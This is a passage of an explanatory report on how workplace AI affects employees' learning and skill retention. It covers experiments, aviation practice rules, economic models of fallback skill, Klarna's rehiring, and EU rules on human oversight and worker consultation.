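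On the first test, students in the sessions with AI scored 6.7 percentage points above the others' average of 56 per cent. A week later, they were still 5.1 points ahead. Their first essays were hardly better, but the essays they wrote a week later without AI were clearer and more relevant to the question. They had spent less of the first session writing and more reading and looking things up.

How students used AI seems to have mattered a great deal. About half the users mainly had it explain things, and a third had it write for them. The first group still had higher test scores a week later, and their unaided essays tended to be better. The second group wrote better essays only while they had AI. The students chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn. The groups were also small, probably no more than a few dozen students each.

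Contractor and Reyes also compare their findings with 13 other randomised experiments. On average, AI raised later results by 0.18 standard deviations. Losses often came from settings where AI could do the practice for the learner, and gains from settings where it acted as a coach. For example, an AI tutor based on the course textbook raised exam results by 0.34 standard deviations.

### From pupils to employees

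Employers can learn very little from the sizes of these effects. The experiments lasted from minutes to a few weeks and used GPT-4 or models of similar age, while people learn a profession over years with AI that keeps improving. The warning about unrestricted help probably does apply to workplaces, since Shen and Tamkin's programmers, who were working professionals, also learned less on average when AI could write the solution.

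Employees may even be more tempted than pupils to let AI do the work. A pupil's exercise is only for learning, but an employer can sell or use what an employee produces, and usually wants it quickly.

Some jobs, however, provide feedback that schoolwork lacks. Tsipursky hypothesises that customer-support agents learned from their AI's suggestions because they could revise a reply, see how the customer reacted and apply the lesson to the next chat. If he is right, officials in the benefits office may learn less. An official who approves a wrong draft may not hear about it until the applicant appeals months later, or may never hear about it. Her office would have to provide the feedback that a support agent gets from the customer's next message.

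### Trying first

Employers have begun testing ways to protect learning, but few have made much progress. Goel, Martin and Kaffe (2026), in *When Everyone Uses AI, Companies Risk Losing Critical Skills*, surveyed 70 senior executives for Boston Consulting Group. Only one in ten companies had a company-wide strategy or targeted measures to prevent skill loss, and a third had never explicitly discussed the problem.

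Junior staff at the oil company Shell now have to define the problem, test their assumptions and produce a basic analysis on their own before they may use AI to refine it. Their own attempt gives them something to compare with the AI's answer. Goel and colleagues report that "early results" include better questions, clearer reasons for decisions and faster progress towards independent work, but they give no figures and mention no comparison group.

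Some medical schools also have students think before they use AI. AAMC's *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?* describes guidance by Youngjin Cho, of the University of Georgia, that students should use their brain first and check AI second. At George Washington University, Rohini Ganjoo sometimes has students solve problems with their laptops closed. This order has some experimental support. Lira and colleagues cite research in which people learned more when they tried a problem before using AI than when they used AI first. Herrmann's sparring partner also works in this order. CHRO Association's *Who will train the next generation if AI takes the first draft* adds a useful step, discussing afterwards how the person's answer differs from the AI's.

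Staged access applies the same idea to a whole career. A newcomer works without AI at first and gets more of it as she becomes competent. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) lists staged access among the methods institutions use, along with a minimum number of unaided cases before any use of AI, but offers no evidence on how well either works. In the benefits office, a new official might decide her first 200 applications without AI, then have it point out gaps in her drafts, and receive complete drafts from it only in her second year. Since people learn at different speeds, each step would be better based on a test without AI than on a fixed number of cases or a fixed period.

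### What airlines do about manual flying

Experienced staff also need practice, a problem airlines have dealt with for longer than most. RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), from an aviation safety group for the Americas, reports that pilots at three large airlines flew by hand for less than five minutes per flight on average.

The US aviation regulator's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (FAA, 2017) lists manoeuvres that airlines must include in training, such as recovering from a stall and flying by hand without reliable airspeed readings. For ordinary flights, it only encourages manual flying when conditions permit, and the captain decides after considering the weather, traffic and the crew's condition. EASA (2013), the European regulator, gives similar advice. The FAA also warns against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports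 them.

Nobody knows how many cases a month an official must handle without AI to stay competent, which is a problem for any office that wants to set a minimum. The best evidence from aviation is a simulator study of 126 airline pilots by Haslbeck and Hoermann, which RASG-PA summarises. Short-haul pilots, who take off and land much more often, flew approaches by hand more accurately than long-haul pilots. Beyond 2,000 or 3,000 flying hours, total experience seemed to matter less than daily practice and the time since flight school. Airlines do not assign pilots to aircraft at random, though, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

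RASG-PA also cites research in which pilots regained up to 75 per cent of their proficiency after as little as five minutes of practice. If other skills came back as easily, handling a few cases a month unaided could be enough to maintain them. But automation seems to damage pilots' ability to work out what has failed more than it damages their manual control, and deciding a benefits case is more like diagnosing a failure than flying by hand.

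None of these findings shows that encouraging manual flying has kept pilots more skilled or prevented accidents. The FAA's *SAFO Survey for Training* is a questionnaire on what airlines did in response to the 2017 advice and contains no results.

Monitoring can discourage practice. Airlines record flight data, and some pilots avoid flying by hand because they fear punishment for a less precise approach. RASG-PA therefore recommends accepting larger deviations from pilots who are practising. A benefits office would need a similar allowance, because officials who must meet the usual quota on days when they work without AI will have good reason to avoid those days.

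### Sessions without AI

Setting aside a day for practice is easier to organise than changing everyday work. Goel and colleagues describe an unnamed large Indian bank that holds a session without AI on the first Friday of every month, in all its business and support functions. Staff discuss case studies, work on design problems, review their teamwork and hear briefings on their industry. An American telecommunications company is introducing a yearly event at which teams have three days to build a working prototype without AI. Goel and colleagues report no measured outcome for either.

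Such sessions exercise skills that AI would otherwise take over, but people mainly keep the skills they practise, so a briefing on the banking industry won't help anyone assess a loan. The benefits office could use its sessions for old applications that went to appeal. Officials would decide each one from the file, then compare their decision and reasons with the tribunal's. This would give them feedback that comes too late in their daily work.

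### Rotation, mentors and training posts

Rotation can give people practice that their own department no longer offers. Some of the trainee surgeons Beane studied arranged this for themselves. Urology trainees, who came from the specialty with the most robotic experience, moved to departments where the senior surgeons were less proficient with the robot and so more willing to let them operate. Beane found such moves among the trainees who became experts, but he did not measure how much rotation contributed, and weak supervision is a drawback. An employer could avoid it, for instance by moving junior officials for a few months to a team that handles unusual cases without AI and has experienced colleagues at hand.

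Protected mentoring time keeps experts involved in the learner's work. Beane reports on research by Callen Anthony at an investment bank, where junior analysts increasingly only collected data while senior partners used algorithms to help value companies. One group ignored this division and did the valuations together. The work took longer and contained mistakes that were hard to catch, but the juniors learned the whole process. The group also discovered that software packages the bank had treated as interchangeable sometimes produced valuations of the same company that differed by billions of dollars. This is one group's experience, and nobody tested the analysts' skills, but it suggests that mentoring can also benefit the seniors, who might never have compared the packages otherwise.

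Mentors need working time to explain cases, because explaining a case takes longer than deciding it. In the survey by Goel and colleagues, a third of executives reported a decline in mentoring, coaching and knowledge sharing, and 53 per cent said junior staff were developing more slowly. AI could take over some of the feedback, since it helped the writers in Lira's study at least as much as professional editors did. A mentor could then leave feedback on a letter's wording to the AI and spend the time explaining why an applicant's account is or isn't credible.

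Newcomers can use these arrangements only if somebody hires them. *The training crisis*, from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, warns that AI targets exactly the work that has trained junior lawyers. The CHRO Association cites a Stanford study that found a 19 per cent relative fall in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. But it also cites a survey of about 1,500 executives in which nearly three times as many expected AI to increase entry-level hiring as expected a decrease.

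An employer can keep entry-level jobs as training posts and accept that for a while the newcomer will produce less than the AI would. Hospitals have long done this with trainee doctors. In robotic surgery, however, trainees had such posts but got too little practice, so a training post should specify what the newcomer will do herself, such as how many applications she decides from the file and who reviews them with her. Few professions require this. Cline notes that American lawyers have a duty to keep up with the benefits and risks of technology, but that no rule protects how they acquire their skills.

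### Training people to use AI

Several programmes that organisations present as protection for human skills mainly teach people to use AI. At the software company Salesforce, small teams include both people who are confident with AI tools and people who are not. France's data protection authority, CNIL, has managers assess how well employees challenge AI output. Other organisations run drills in which the AI is set up to give wrong or unexpected answers. Such training is useful, and EU law includes a duty concerning AI literacy, but the training doesn't give people practice in doing the task without AI.

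An official can recognise a faulty draft only if she knows both how the AI tends to fail and what a correct decision looks like. A course on AI can teach her only the first. In the consulting experiment, GPT-4 users who had received an introduction to writing prompts did worse than those who had not on the problem beyond the model's abilities.

An employer does not have to preserve every skill. Robert Wachter, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told AAMC that he no longer knows how to read a map, "and that's fine". A skill is worth regular practice if people need it when the AI fails, use it to check the AI's work, or build other skills on it, as the FAA believes pilots do with manual flying. In the benefits office, weighing contradictory evidence about an applicant's income is worth practising for all three reasons, but remembering the layout of a standard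 letter probably isn't worth practising for any of them.

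## What do these goals cost in efficiency, and when do they pay?

An official who practises by deciding an application from the file, without the AI, takes longer than the AI would and may well be wrong more often. This practice is expensive across a whole workforce, and so are careful review, mentoring and meetings about warnings. Employers pay most of these costs immediately, but many of the benefits come years later and go partly to other people.

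### The case for efficiency first

The strongest reason to put efficiency first is that customers and applicants benefit from it. Someone waiting for housing benefit wants the right decision soon. If the AI is right on 95 per cent of applications and the official on 80 per cent, every application she decides alone for the sake of her skills puts an applicant at higher risk of error. The applicant did not agree to this and gets nothing in return. Keeping people involved as reviewers doesn't solve the problem, since Vaccaro and colleagues found that people made the results worse, on average, when the AI was better at the task than they were.

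Fallback skill is also worth little if the AI hardly ever fails. An office whose AI is down for one day a year can let applications wait until the next morning. It could pay for a second AI from another supplier, which may well cost less than keeping forty officials in practice. (A second AI would not help much if a new law confused both of them.)

People have often worried about losing skills that turned out not to matter. Margondai and colleagues point out that Plato condemned writing for similar reasons, yet few people today think that literacy has weakened the human mind. An employer that protects every skill will spend money on some that nobody will need.

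These are good arguments for automating data entry and standard letters, but they are weaker for work in which a failure does serious harm, the task cannot wait for an AI outage to end, and the skill takes years to rebuild.

### Who pays, and when?

| Cost or return | Who bears or receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Cost: slower output | The employer, and customers who wait longer | At once |
| Cost: review time | The employer, or the staff if their quota stays the same | As long as the AI is in use |
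| Cost: training and practice | The employer, or workers who learn in their own time or for lower pay | Heavily at first, then regularly |
| Cost: coordination | Managers and teams | Mostly while the AI is new or changing |
| Return: fewer costly errors | Customers first, then the employer through fewer complaints and claims | Irregularly, from the start |
| Return: fallback skill | The employer, and the worker, who takes it with her if she leaves | When the AI fails, perhaps years later |
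| Return: retention | The employer, which recruits less often | After months or years |
| Return: a better process | The employer and later customers | Once somebody collects and uses the corrections |

Employers can also overestimate how much efficiency they give up for these goals. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), a large behavioural study, found that tasks can feel shorter with AI because they take less effort. An organisation should therefore time the work instead of asking staff how much time the AI saves them.

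Suppose the benefits office has officials decide 100 of its 1,000 monthly applications without AI. Each takes 15 minutes longer than approving a draft, which adds 25 hours a month. At €40 an hour, the practice costs €12,000 a year. Officials compare their decisions with the AI's before sending them out, so they should catch most of the extra errors.

Once a year, a change in the law makes the AI useless for a month, and officials have to decide all 1,000 applications themselves. If practice has kept their accuracy at 80 per cent instead of 60, the office makes 200 fewer wrong decisions, and the practice costs €60 for each one avoided. If the AI fails like this only once in ten years, that cost rises to €600.

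Even €600 may be worth paying, because an applicant whom the office wrongly refuses could lose her flat. But the office's accounts include only the cost of her appeal, if she makes one. An office that looks only at its own costs will therefore spend too little on skills. The example also assumes that 100 cases a month are enough practice, but nobody knows whether they are.

### A model of the human fallback

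Singh and colleagues built an economic model of this trade-off. A firm has an AI that does a task better than its workers whenever it works, but sometimes it fails and the worker has to do the task alone. In each of two periods, the firm chooses the engagement share, the share of the work it routes through a person instead of leaving to the AI alone. The values in the last column are invented.

| Element | Symbol | Example |
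|---|---|---|
| Worker's skill: share of tasks she completes correctly on her own | *s* | 0.60 |
| AI capability: share of tasks the AI completes correctly when it functions | *α* | 0.90 |
| AI failure probability | *π* | 0.10 |
| Engagement share | *h* | 0 to 1 |
| Influence: how far full engagement pulls the result from the AI's level towards the worker's | *δ* | 0.50 |

The model works in four steps:

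1. When the AI functions, the firm completes *α + δh(s − α)* of its tasks. Because the worker is less skilled than the AI, more engagement means fewer correct tasks.
2. When the AI fails, the firm completes only *s*, whatever the engagement share.
3. On average, it completes *(1 − π)[α + δh(s − α)] + πs*.
4. The worker carries forward a skill of *s + (1 − π)[h(φπ + γ) − γ](α − s)* into the next period. Here *φ* is the rate at which engaged workers learn and *γ* the rate at which skill erodes when the AI does the work.

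If both rates are 0.3, the example gives these results:

| Engagement share | Correct tasks now, per 100 | Skill carried forward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.0 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 80.3 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 73.5 | 0.61 |

With full engagement, the firm gets 13.5 fewer tasks right per 100 now. The worker's higher skill adds only 0.9 of a task in the next period, because it helps only in the 10 per cent of cases where the AI fails. This firm would therefore do best to leave everything to the AI.

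More generally, and leaving aside wages and discounting, engagement pays for itself as a fallback only if:

*π × (φπ + γ) > δ*

In the example, the left side is 0.033 and the right side is 0.5. In Singh and colleagues' illustration of a firm that does invest in skill, the AI fails 45 per cent of the time at first and 35 per cent later, and the influence is only 0.05. Few employers would rely on an AI that poor. The model therefore shows that fallback skill can justify engagement, but not that it usually does.

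The model probably understates the case for full engagement, though, because it gives equal weight to all tasks and covers only two periods. Even with the figures in the example, full engagement is worthwhile if a task during a failure matters at least 15 times as much as an ordinary one. That is quite plausible for a surgeon but implausible for someone who writes product descriptions.

### The least skilled or the most skilled?

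So far, workers have had only one firm to work for. Singh and colleagues then add a second, identical firm, let workers choose between the two, and report three findings about what this changes.

The first is about which workers a firm engages. If workers can't move, the firm invests most in the least skilled. It wants workers to be only skilled enough to take over from the AI, and it must later pay for any skill they gain. In the model, wages rise faster the more skilled a worker already is, so a unit of skill is cheapest to build in the least skilled workers.

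If workers can move between firms, the same wage curve may lead a firm to shift its investment from its least skilled workers to the most skilled of those still below the AI's level. Both firms pay the market wage for a given skill, so a firm attracts people by offering a job that will raise their future pay. Workers who are already good respond most to such an offer, because an extra unit of skill raises their pay the most. Engaging them also reduces current output only slightly, because they are almost as good as the AI.

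The second finding is that two kinds of progress in AI can have opposite effects. Without mobility, a more reliable AI reduces engagement because the firm needs its fallback less often, while a more capable AI, meaning one that does better work when it functions, makes no difference. With mobility, a more capable AI raises engagement because workers have more to learn, and a more reliable one can raise or lower it. In one numerical example, engagement is highest when the AI fails about half the time. This result assumes that people learn most from an AI that often works and often fails, and it weakens or disappears under other assumptions about learning.

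The third finding is that mobility can change total investment. If workers give little weight to what a job will teach them, firms usually invest less than they would without mobility, and never more. Two identical firms can also end up investing differently. In one example, one firm engages its workers fully and the other does not engage its workers at all. Some of the trained workers later move to the second firm, which earns about 3.6 per cent more than the first.

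Nobody has tested these predictions on real firms. The model also assumes that anyone who is at least as good as the AI keeps her skill without practice, which is hard to reconcile with the accountants' experience described earlier. But the first finding is a useful warning for an organisation that wants everyone to develop. A benefits office with fixed pay scales and strong competition for staff may end up giving its best officials the interesting cases and everyone else drafts to approve. This would resemble the key-user scheme in the car plant.

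### Who pays for a skill that can leave?

A firm that trains nobody can earn more than one that trains its staff, because an employer may not recover what it spends on training. The economist Gary Becker analysed this problem in 1962. Suppose training an official costs her employer €10,000 in lost output and makes her worth €5,000 a year more to any employer. If another employer offers her €5,000 a year more, her own has to match the offer or lose her. Either way, it never recovers the €10,000.

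Becker concluded that in a competitive market, workers would pay for portable skills themselves by accepting lower wages while they learn. Employers would help pay only for skills that are useless elsewhere, such as knowing how one agency's old files work. In practice, employers do pay for some training in portable skills. Singh and colleagues note that Acemoglu and Pischke explained this in 1999 by frictions in the labour market, especially where pay rises less than skill does.

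Becker's solution suits an apprentice better than an experienced official. An apprentice accepts low pay because she will earn more later. The official would have to accept a pay cut just to keep her current skill, and she can hardly see the skill she would otherwise lose. If all employers had to provide a minimum of practice, none could gain an advantage by leaving that practice to the others.

Catrinescu (2026), in *The Capability Transfer*, estimates that workers in a reference team financed 93 per cent of the cost of building the expertise that AI now replaces. In her model of a firm with junior and senior staff, the savings from AI come immediately, but output starts to fall in 2032, when the firm begins to run short of senior staff. The loss reaches 1.5 per cent by 2035 and 9 per cent by 2050. These dates come from rates and an adoption curve that she assumed, so they are not forecasts.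 The delay is still plausible because, as Brookings argues, today's experts acquired their judgement without AI.

### The augmentation trap

A delayed loss matters most when the person who decides will have left before it arrives. In *The Augmentation Trap*, Caosun and Aral (2026) model a decision-maker who sets how heavily a worker uses AI. In their model, AI raises output immediately but takes away practice, so the worker's skill slowly falls to a lower level.

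A worker who foresees all this may still reasonably choose to use AI, because the early gains can outweigh the later losses. She then ends up producing less than she did before she had AI, which Caosun and Aral call steady-state loss. It becomes the augmentation trap when somebody else makes the choice, or ignores what her skill is worth to her, and she is worse off over her career than if AI had never arrived.

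In their illustration, a manager with a three-year horizon sets AI use at 0.26, while a worker planning ten years ahead would choose 0.14. If use stays at 0.26, their equations imply that output first rises by about 22 per cent. It drops below its old level after about five years and eventually settles 6 per cent below it. By then the manager is long gone. Over the worker's career, the gains and losses roughly cancel out, so even a modest value of her skill outside this job puts her in the trap. (These figures come from the first version of the paper, which Caosun and Aral have since revised.)

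The trap does not affect every job. Caosun and Aral suggest that experienced doctors who use diagnostic AI gain in the long run because the AI's benefit depends on their judgement, while entry-level financial analysts who let a language model write drafts end up worse off. Full automation is beneficial if the AI alone produces more than the worker could at her best, as with data entry. These examples illustrate the model and are not based on measurements.

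*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) uses a different model and also finds that more help from AI can lower productivity in the long run, because people with more help put in less effort and so develop less skill. It suggests remedial training and "usage frictions", which make AI slightly less convenient so that people keep thinking. Having officials judge cases before they see the draft is one such friction, though it limits their freedom to choose how they work.

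An employer could also address a manager's short horizon directly by basing part of her assessment on how well her staff perform without AI, including after she has moved to another post. She would then have a reason to care about a loss that she would otherwise leave to her successor.

### How much practice does a skill need?

Singh and colleagues' model also implies how much engagement keeps a skill constant. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, applies their formula to several occupations. People learn only from engaged work in which the AI fails, so learning is *φπh*. They forget in proportion to the work they leave to the AI, so the loss is *γ(1 − h)*. Setting the two equal gives:

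*h = γ ÷ (φπ + γ)*

If people learn and forget at the same rate, maintaining the same skill requires an engagement share of 77 per cent when the AI fails in 30 per cent of cases, and 91 per cent when it fails in 10 per cent. An AI that fails less often therefore requires more human work, because people learn only from its failures.

Bauer also considers what happens if people learn something from checking correct output. The columns below differ in how much people are assumed to learn from this compared with a failure, and the rates of learning and forgetting are again equal.

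| AI failure rate | Nothing | A fifth as much | Half as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 77% | 69% | 61% |
| 10% | 91% | 78% | 65% |
| 1% | 99% | 83% | 66% |

If workers learn half as much from checking correct output, the required share at a 10 per cent failure rate falls from 91 to about 65 per cent, and further improvements in the AI hardly change that share.

All these values are assumptions. Bauer's own figures, 92 per cent for radiology and 75 per cent for software development, are based on rates he chose for their plausible order of magnitude. He runs a compliance consultancy and has published a book for practitioners that draws on this work, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

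Bauer believes that people learn little from checking correct output. He cites a study in which inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly, but only 19.8 per cent when the AI's suggestion was wrong. This is evidence that wrong suggestions mislead people, but it doesn't show that they learn little from checking correct ones. The senior patent lawyers got better at correcting drafts while working with AI, so people probably do learn from some kinds of checking.

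The formula also leaves out practice without AI, which is the obvious remedy. Old appeal cases, for example, can teach an official something whether or not the AI would have failed on them. If every such case teaches as much as an AI failure does, the required share is *γ ÷ (φ + γ)*, however reliable the AI is. That is 50 per cent if people learn and forget at the same rate, and 20 per cent if they learn four times as fast as they forget. Such a ratio is possible for some skills, since some pilots regained much of their manual skill within minutes.

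An organisation can choose to maintain the skill of only some of its staff. If a fifth of the officials handle 91 per cent of their cases themselves and the rest leave all of theirs to the AI, people handle only 18 per cent of the office's work. This is much cheaper than maintaining everyone's skill, but most of the staff would lose theirs.

### Losses that are hard to reverse

*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) shows how an employer that tries AI could be unable to go back if it disappoints. In the model, people tend to copy colleagues who do better, with or without AI. Those who work without AI become more skilled, and those who use it lose skill. AI-assisted work also becomes less valuable as more people use AI, because it all looks alike.

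In the simplest version of the model, expert work without AI has a value of 1. As the benefit of AI rises, most people work without it until the benefit reaches 0.925, when adoption suddenly jumps. If the benefit then falls, they don't go back until it reaches 0.325. As it falls between these values, an expert would do better working alone, but hardly anyone is still an expert. This lock-in is weaker if people change their way of working less often, but they may then split into a skilled group and a group that depends on AI.

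Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, finds that even a temporary advantage for AI, such as a period of low prices, can leave people dependent on AI after the advantage ends. In his model, the point at which a fully dependent population returns to working without AI depends on how quickly people relearn, not how quickly they forgot.

In these models, people imitate each other and no employer plans ahead. A real organisation can order everyone to retrain, so it should find it easier to return to working without AI, as long as it still has somebody who can teach. A benefits office that wants to be able to leave its supplier therefore has a reason to keep a few officials who decide cases without AI. Being unable to go back would harm the office only if the AI became worse or more expensive.

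### Klarna's partial retreat

The Swedish payments company Klarna gave customer-service work to AI and then hired people again. In early 2024, it announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million chats in its first month, two thirds of the total. Fortune (2024) reported the company's claim that the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna stopped hiring, and Finextra reports that its workforce shrank from 5,000 to 3,800 within a year as people left. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, hoped to reduce it to 2,000. He promised the remaining employees part of the savings through faster pay rises.

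In May 2025, Siemiatkowski said cost had weighed too heavily in these decisions and the result was "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). *PYMNTS's Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* describes the new plan to let customers always reach a person. Klarna was testing a group of remote workers who could log in much as Uber drivers do, and hoped they would replace the few thousand agents it employed through outside firms.

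The rehiring was limited. Apart from these freelance agents, Klarna still did not replace employees who left. The assistant continued to handle about two thirds of inquiries, according to *Outsource Accelerator's Klarna reverses AI-only customer service, rehires human agents*. In a statement in *10minhotel's Klarna changes its AI tune and again recruits humans for customer service*, the company said response times had improved by 82 per cent since the launch and repeat issues had fallen by 25 per cent. *Sacra's Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* reports that by early 2026, Klarna was presenting human support as a service for VIPs and said the assistant matched more than 850 agents.

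All of these performance figures come from Klarna, which has an interest in appearing efficient. If they are roughly right, most of the automation worked, and the mistake was making it too hard to reach a person. Klarna could easily count the savings in wages but took longer to notice the loss of quality.

Klarna's case is weak evidence about lost skills, because nothing suggests that its agents had forgotten how to help customers. Klarna could also find new agents fairly easily, and according to Sacra it looked for some among its own customers. A hospital could not replace experienced radiologists this way. Klarna's freelance agents bear part of the cost of its flexible staffing, since they may earn less when few customers ask for a person.

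### Cars without drivers

Waymo's self-driving taxis are a clearer success for fuller automation. Singh and colleagues cite a comparison over 7.1 million miles in which the cars, with nobody at the wheel, crashed less often than human benchmarks. Watching the road all day in case the software failed would be a dull job, and research on monitoring gives little reason to expect a person to do it well.

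When a Waymo car meets an ambiguous situation, it contacts a remote human specialist for guidance. The company can therefore concentrate training and practice on its specialists instead of keeping a driver alert in every car. A benefits office could do the same for routine applications, but only if its AI can identify the cases it cannot handle.

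## Who decides how AI enters the work, and what does the law require?

Waymo could decide on its own that remote specialists would handle ambiguous situations, because its cars had no drivers to consult. But a benefits office that gives its difficult cases to a few specialists changes the jobs of all its other officials. They may object, and the outcome depends on how much say their employer or the law gives them.

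### Why ask the people who do the work?

Workers know about exceptions that the written procedure leaves out. An official may know that a waiter's income halves every November, while a system trained on yearly averages would flag the waiter's claim each winter. Because the procedure doesn't mention waiters, neither the manager nor the supplier would think to test for this.

Workers also bear costs that a manager may not count, such as losing their pauses or a skill that other employers would pay for.

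Participation is also part of the goal, since human-centred AI means, among other things, that people keep influence over their work. An employer that designs an excellent job without consulting its workers has not met that part of the goal. But workers can be wrong, and they have interests of their own. Officials might defend a slow procedure because they are used to it, while the applicants who wait longer have no say in the decision.

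### Informed, consulted or able to refuse

| Right | In the benefits office | What officials can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The manager announces that AI drafts will start in March | They can prepare, or complain |
| Consultation | She presents the plan, hears objections and then decides | They can persuade her |
| Co-determination | The drafts cannot start until she and the staff's representatives agree | They can hold out for changes |

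Co-determination works as a veto, though seldom an absolute one, because an arbitrator usually settles a deadlock.

The labour lawyers Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that workers have no real influence if they first hear about a system shortly before its installation. By then the office has signed the contract and budgeted for the savings. Consultation may also miss the workers concerned. In the OECD's survey of managers, 63 per cent of firms said they consulted workers about algorithmic management, but they mainly consulted managers, according to *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* by TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD.

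Even a veto doesn't help workers much if they can't say what they would prefer. Scandinavian unions recognised this in the 1970s. The Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union worked with the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard so that its members could study the planning systems in their own factories and form their own demands. The agreements that followed gave employees a right to information about new computer systems and let them elect representatives who specialised in these systems.

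The UTOPIA project of the early 1980s went further. Graphic workers' unions and researchers designed tools for laying out newspaper pages, and typographers tried out mock-ups before the software existed. This let them show what they needed to do good work, which is hard to explain in a meeting. Newspapers mostly adopted other software, so the project had more influence on design methods than on typographers' jobs. These projects are the origin of participatory design, in which a system's future users help design it.

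### What the AI Act requires

The main duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits, so the benefits office's system almost certainly counts. They also include AI used to select job applicants, influence promotion or dismissal, monitor performance, or allocate tasks according to workers' behaviour or traits.

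The car plant's warning system probably falls outside this group, because its purpose is to prevent breakdowns, not injuries. It would become high-risk if managers used its records to evaluate the operators.

Article 14 requires providers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay aware of automation bias, override a result and stop the system.

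The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. Employers must inform the affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work.

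These two articles cover much of what a reviewer needs to catch mistakes, but they don't mention time or a reason to look for them. "Support" could include time, but Article 26 also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. An office that gives reviewers twenty seconds per approval could therefore argue that Article 26 leaves that limit up to the office.

The Act gives workers only a right to be informed, the weakest of the three rights. It covers workers who will be "subject to" the system. That clearly includes anyone the AI evaluates, but perhaps not an official who only works with its drafts. The Act leaves existing duties to consult in place, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 92* makes clear. A 2002 EU directive already requires all but the smallest employers to consult on decisions likely to substantially change how work is organised.

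Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to all AI systems, whatever their risk. It covers the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly and recognise its risks, but not their ability to do the job without it.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the EU's AI Act with effect from 27 July 2026. The table draws on *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, and on the delays listed in the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

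| Provision | Before | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4, AI literacy | Organisations had to do their best to ensure a sufficient level among staff | They must take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee any individual's level |
| Article 14, human oversight | Due to apply from 2 August 2026, or 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products | Applies from 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
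| Article 26, deployers' duties | Same dates as Article 14 | Same new dates as Article 14 |

The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit Article 14 for some regulated products, if other EU law protects people at least as well. This power does not extend to Article 26.

The EU said it made the changes because technical standards and national authorities were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected, and because the literacy duty was particularly hard on smaller firms. The AI Act will now oblige the benefits office to appoint competent overseers from December 2027. Some rules already apply, including a ban on using AI to infer employees' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

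### Decisions by software alone

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The law allows exceptions for contracts, consent and specific legislation, but people generally keep the right to have a person intervene and to contest the result.

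A decision still falls under Article 22 of the GDPR if a human reviews it only nominally. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in favour of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated, because the company had not shown that its staff played more than a symbolic part in the decisions. An office whose officials approve refusals in twenty seconds risks a similar ruling. The article protects the person affected by the decision, here the applicant, but doesn't improve the official's job.

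The Platform Work Directive of 2024 gives more rights to people who find work through apps such as Uber. About 43 million people in the EU work this way, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) lists the main rights: information about automated systems, human review of significant decisions, and a way to contest those decisions. Only a person may decide to suspend or close a worker's account.

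The directive also protects staff who oversee the software from dismissal or discipline for doing that job, including when they override its decisions. The AI Act has no such rule for staff who oversee AI systems for deployers. Such a rule would be useful in the benefits office, where an official takes a bigger risk by rejecting a draft than by accepting it.

Only four member states met the deadline of 2 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law, Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, names them as Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania. A month before the deadline, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) wrote in *Employees without Employers* that in Germany, which went on to miss it, the chamber that represents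 the states had urged the government to present a bill.

### A law for ordinary workplaces?

None of these laws covers all algorithmic management in ordinary jobs. The directive applies only to platforms, and the AI Act leaves out software that doesn't count as AI, such as a simple program that ranks warehouse workers by speed. The GDPR protects personal data, but, as Aloisi and De Stefano point out, a system can protect privacy and still set unreasonable targets.

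In December 2025 the European Parliament called for a directive to close this gap. According to *Towards a quality jobs act* (Pape, 2026), a briefing for Parliament's members, the directive should guarantee transparency, human oversight and consultation, and safeguard workers' autonomy. In January 2026 Parliament asked for an individual right to training during working hours.

Only the Commission can propose such a law. Its plans for a Quality Jobs Act include algorithmic management, and it consulted employers and unions on them until 28 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026). By 7 December it had not published a proposal. Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026) gave 15 December as the expected date and reported that unions already wanted the Commission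 to rework the act. Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on it, so employers are unlikely to face new duties for some years.

Aloisi and De Stefano want the act to make employers assess the risks to workers' autonomy before introducing a system and while using it. That would go further than the present rules, but an employer could presumably still record a loss of autonomy and accept it.

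### German works councils

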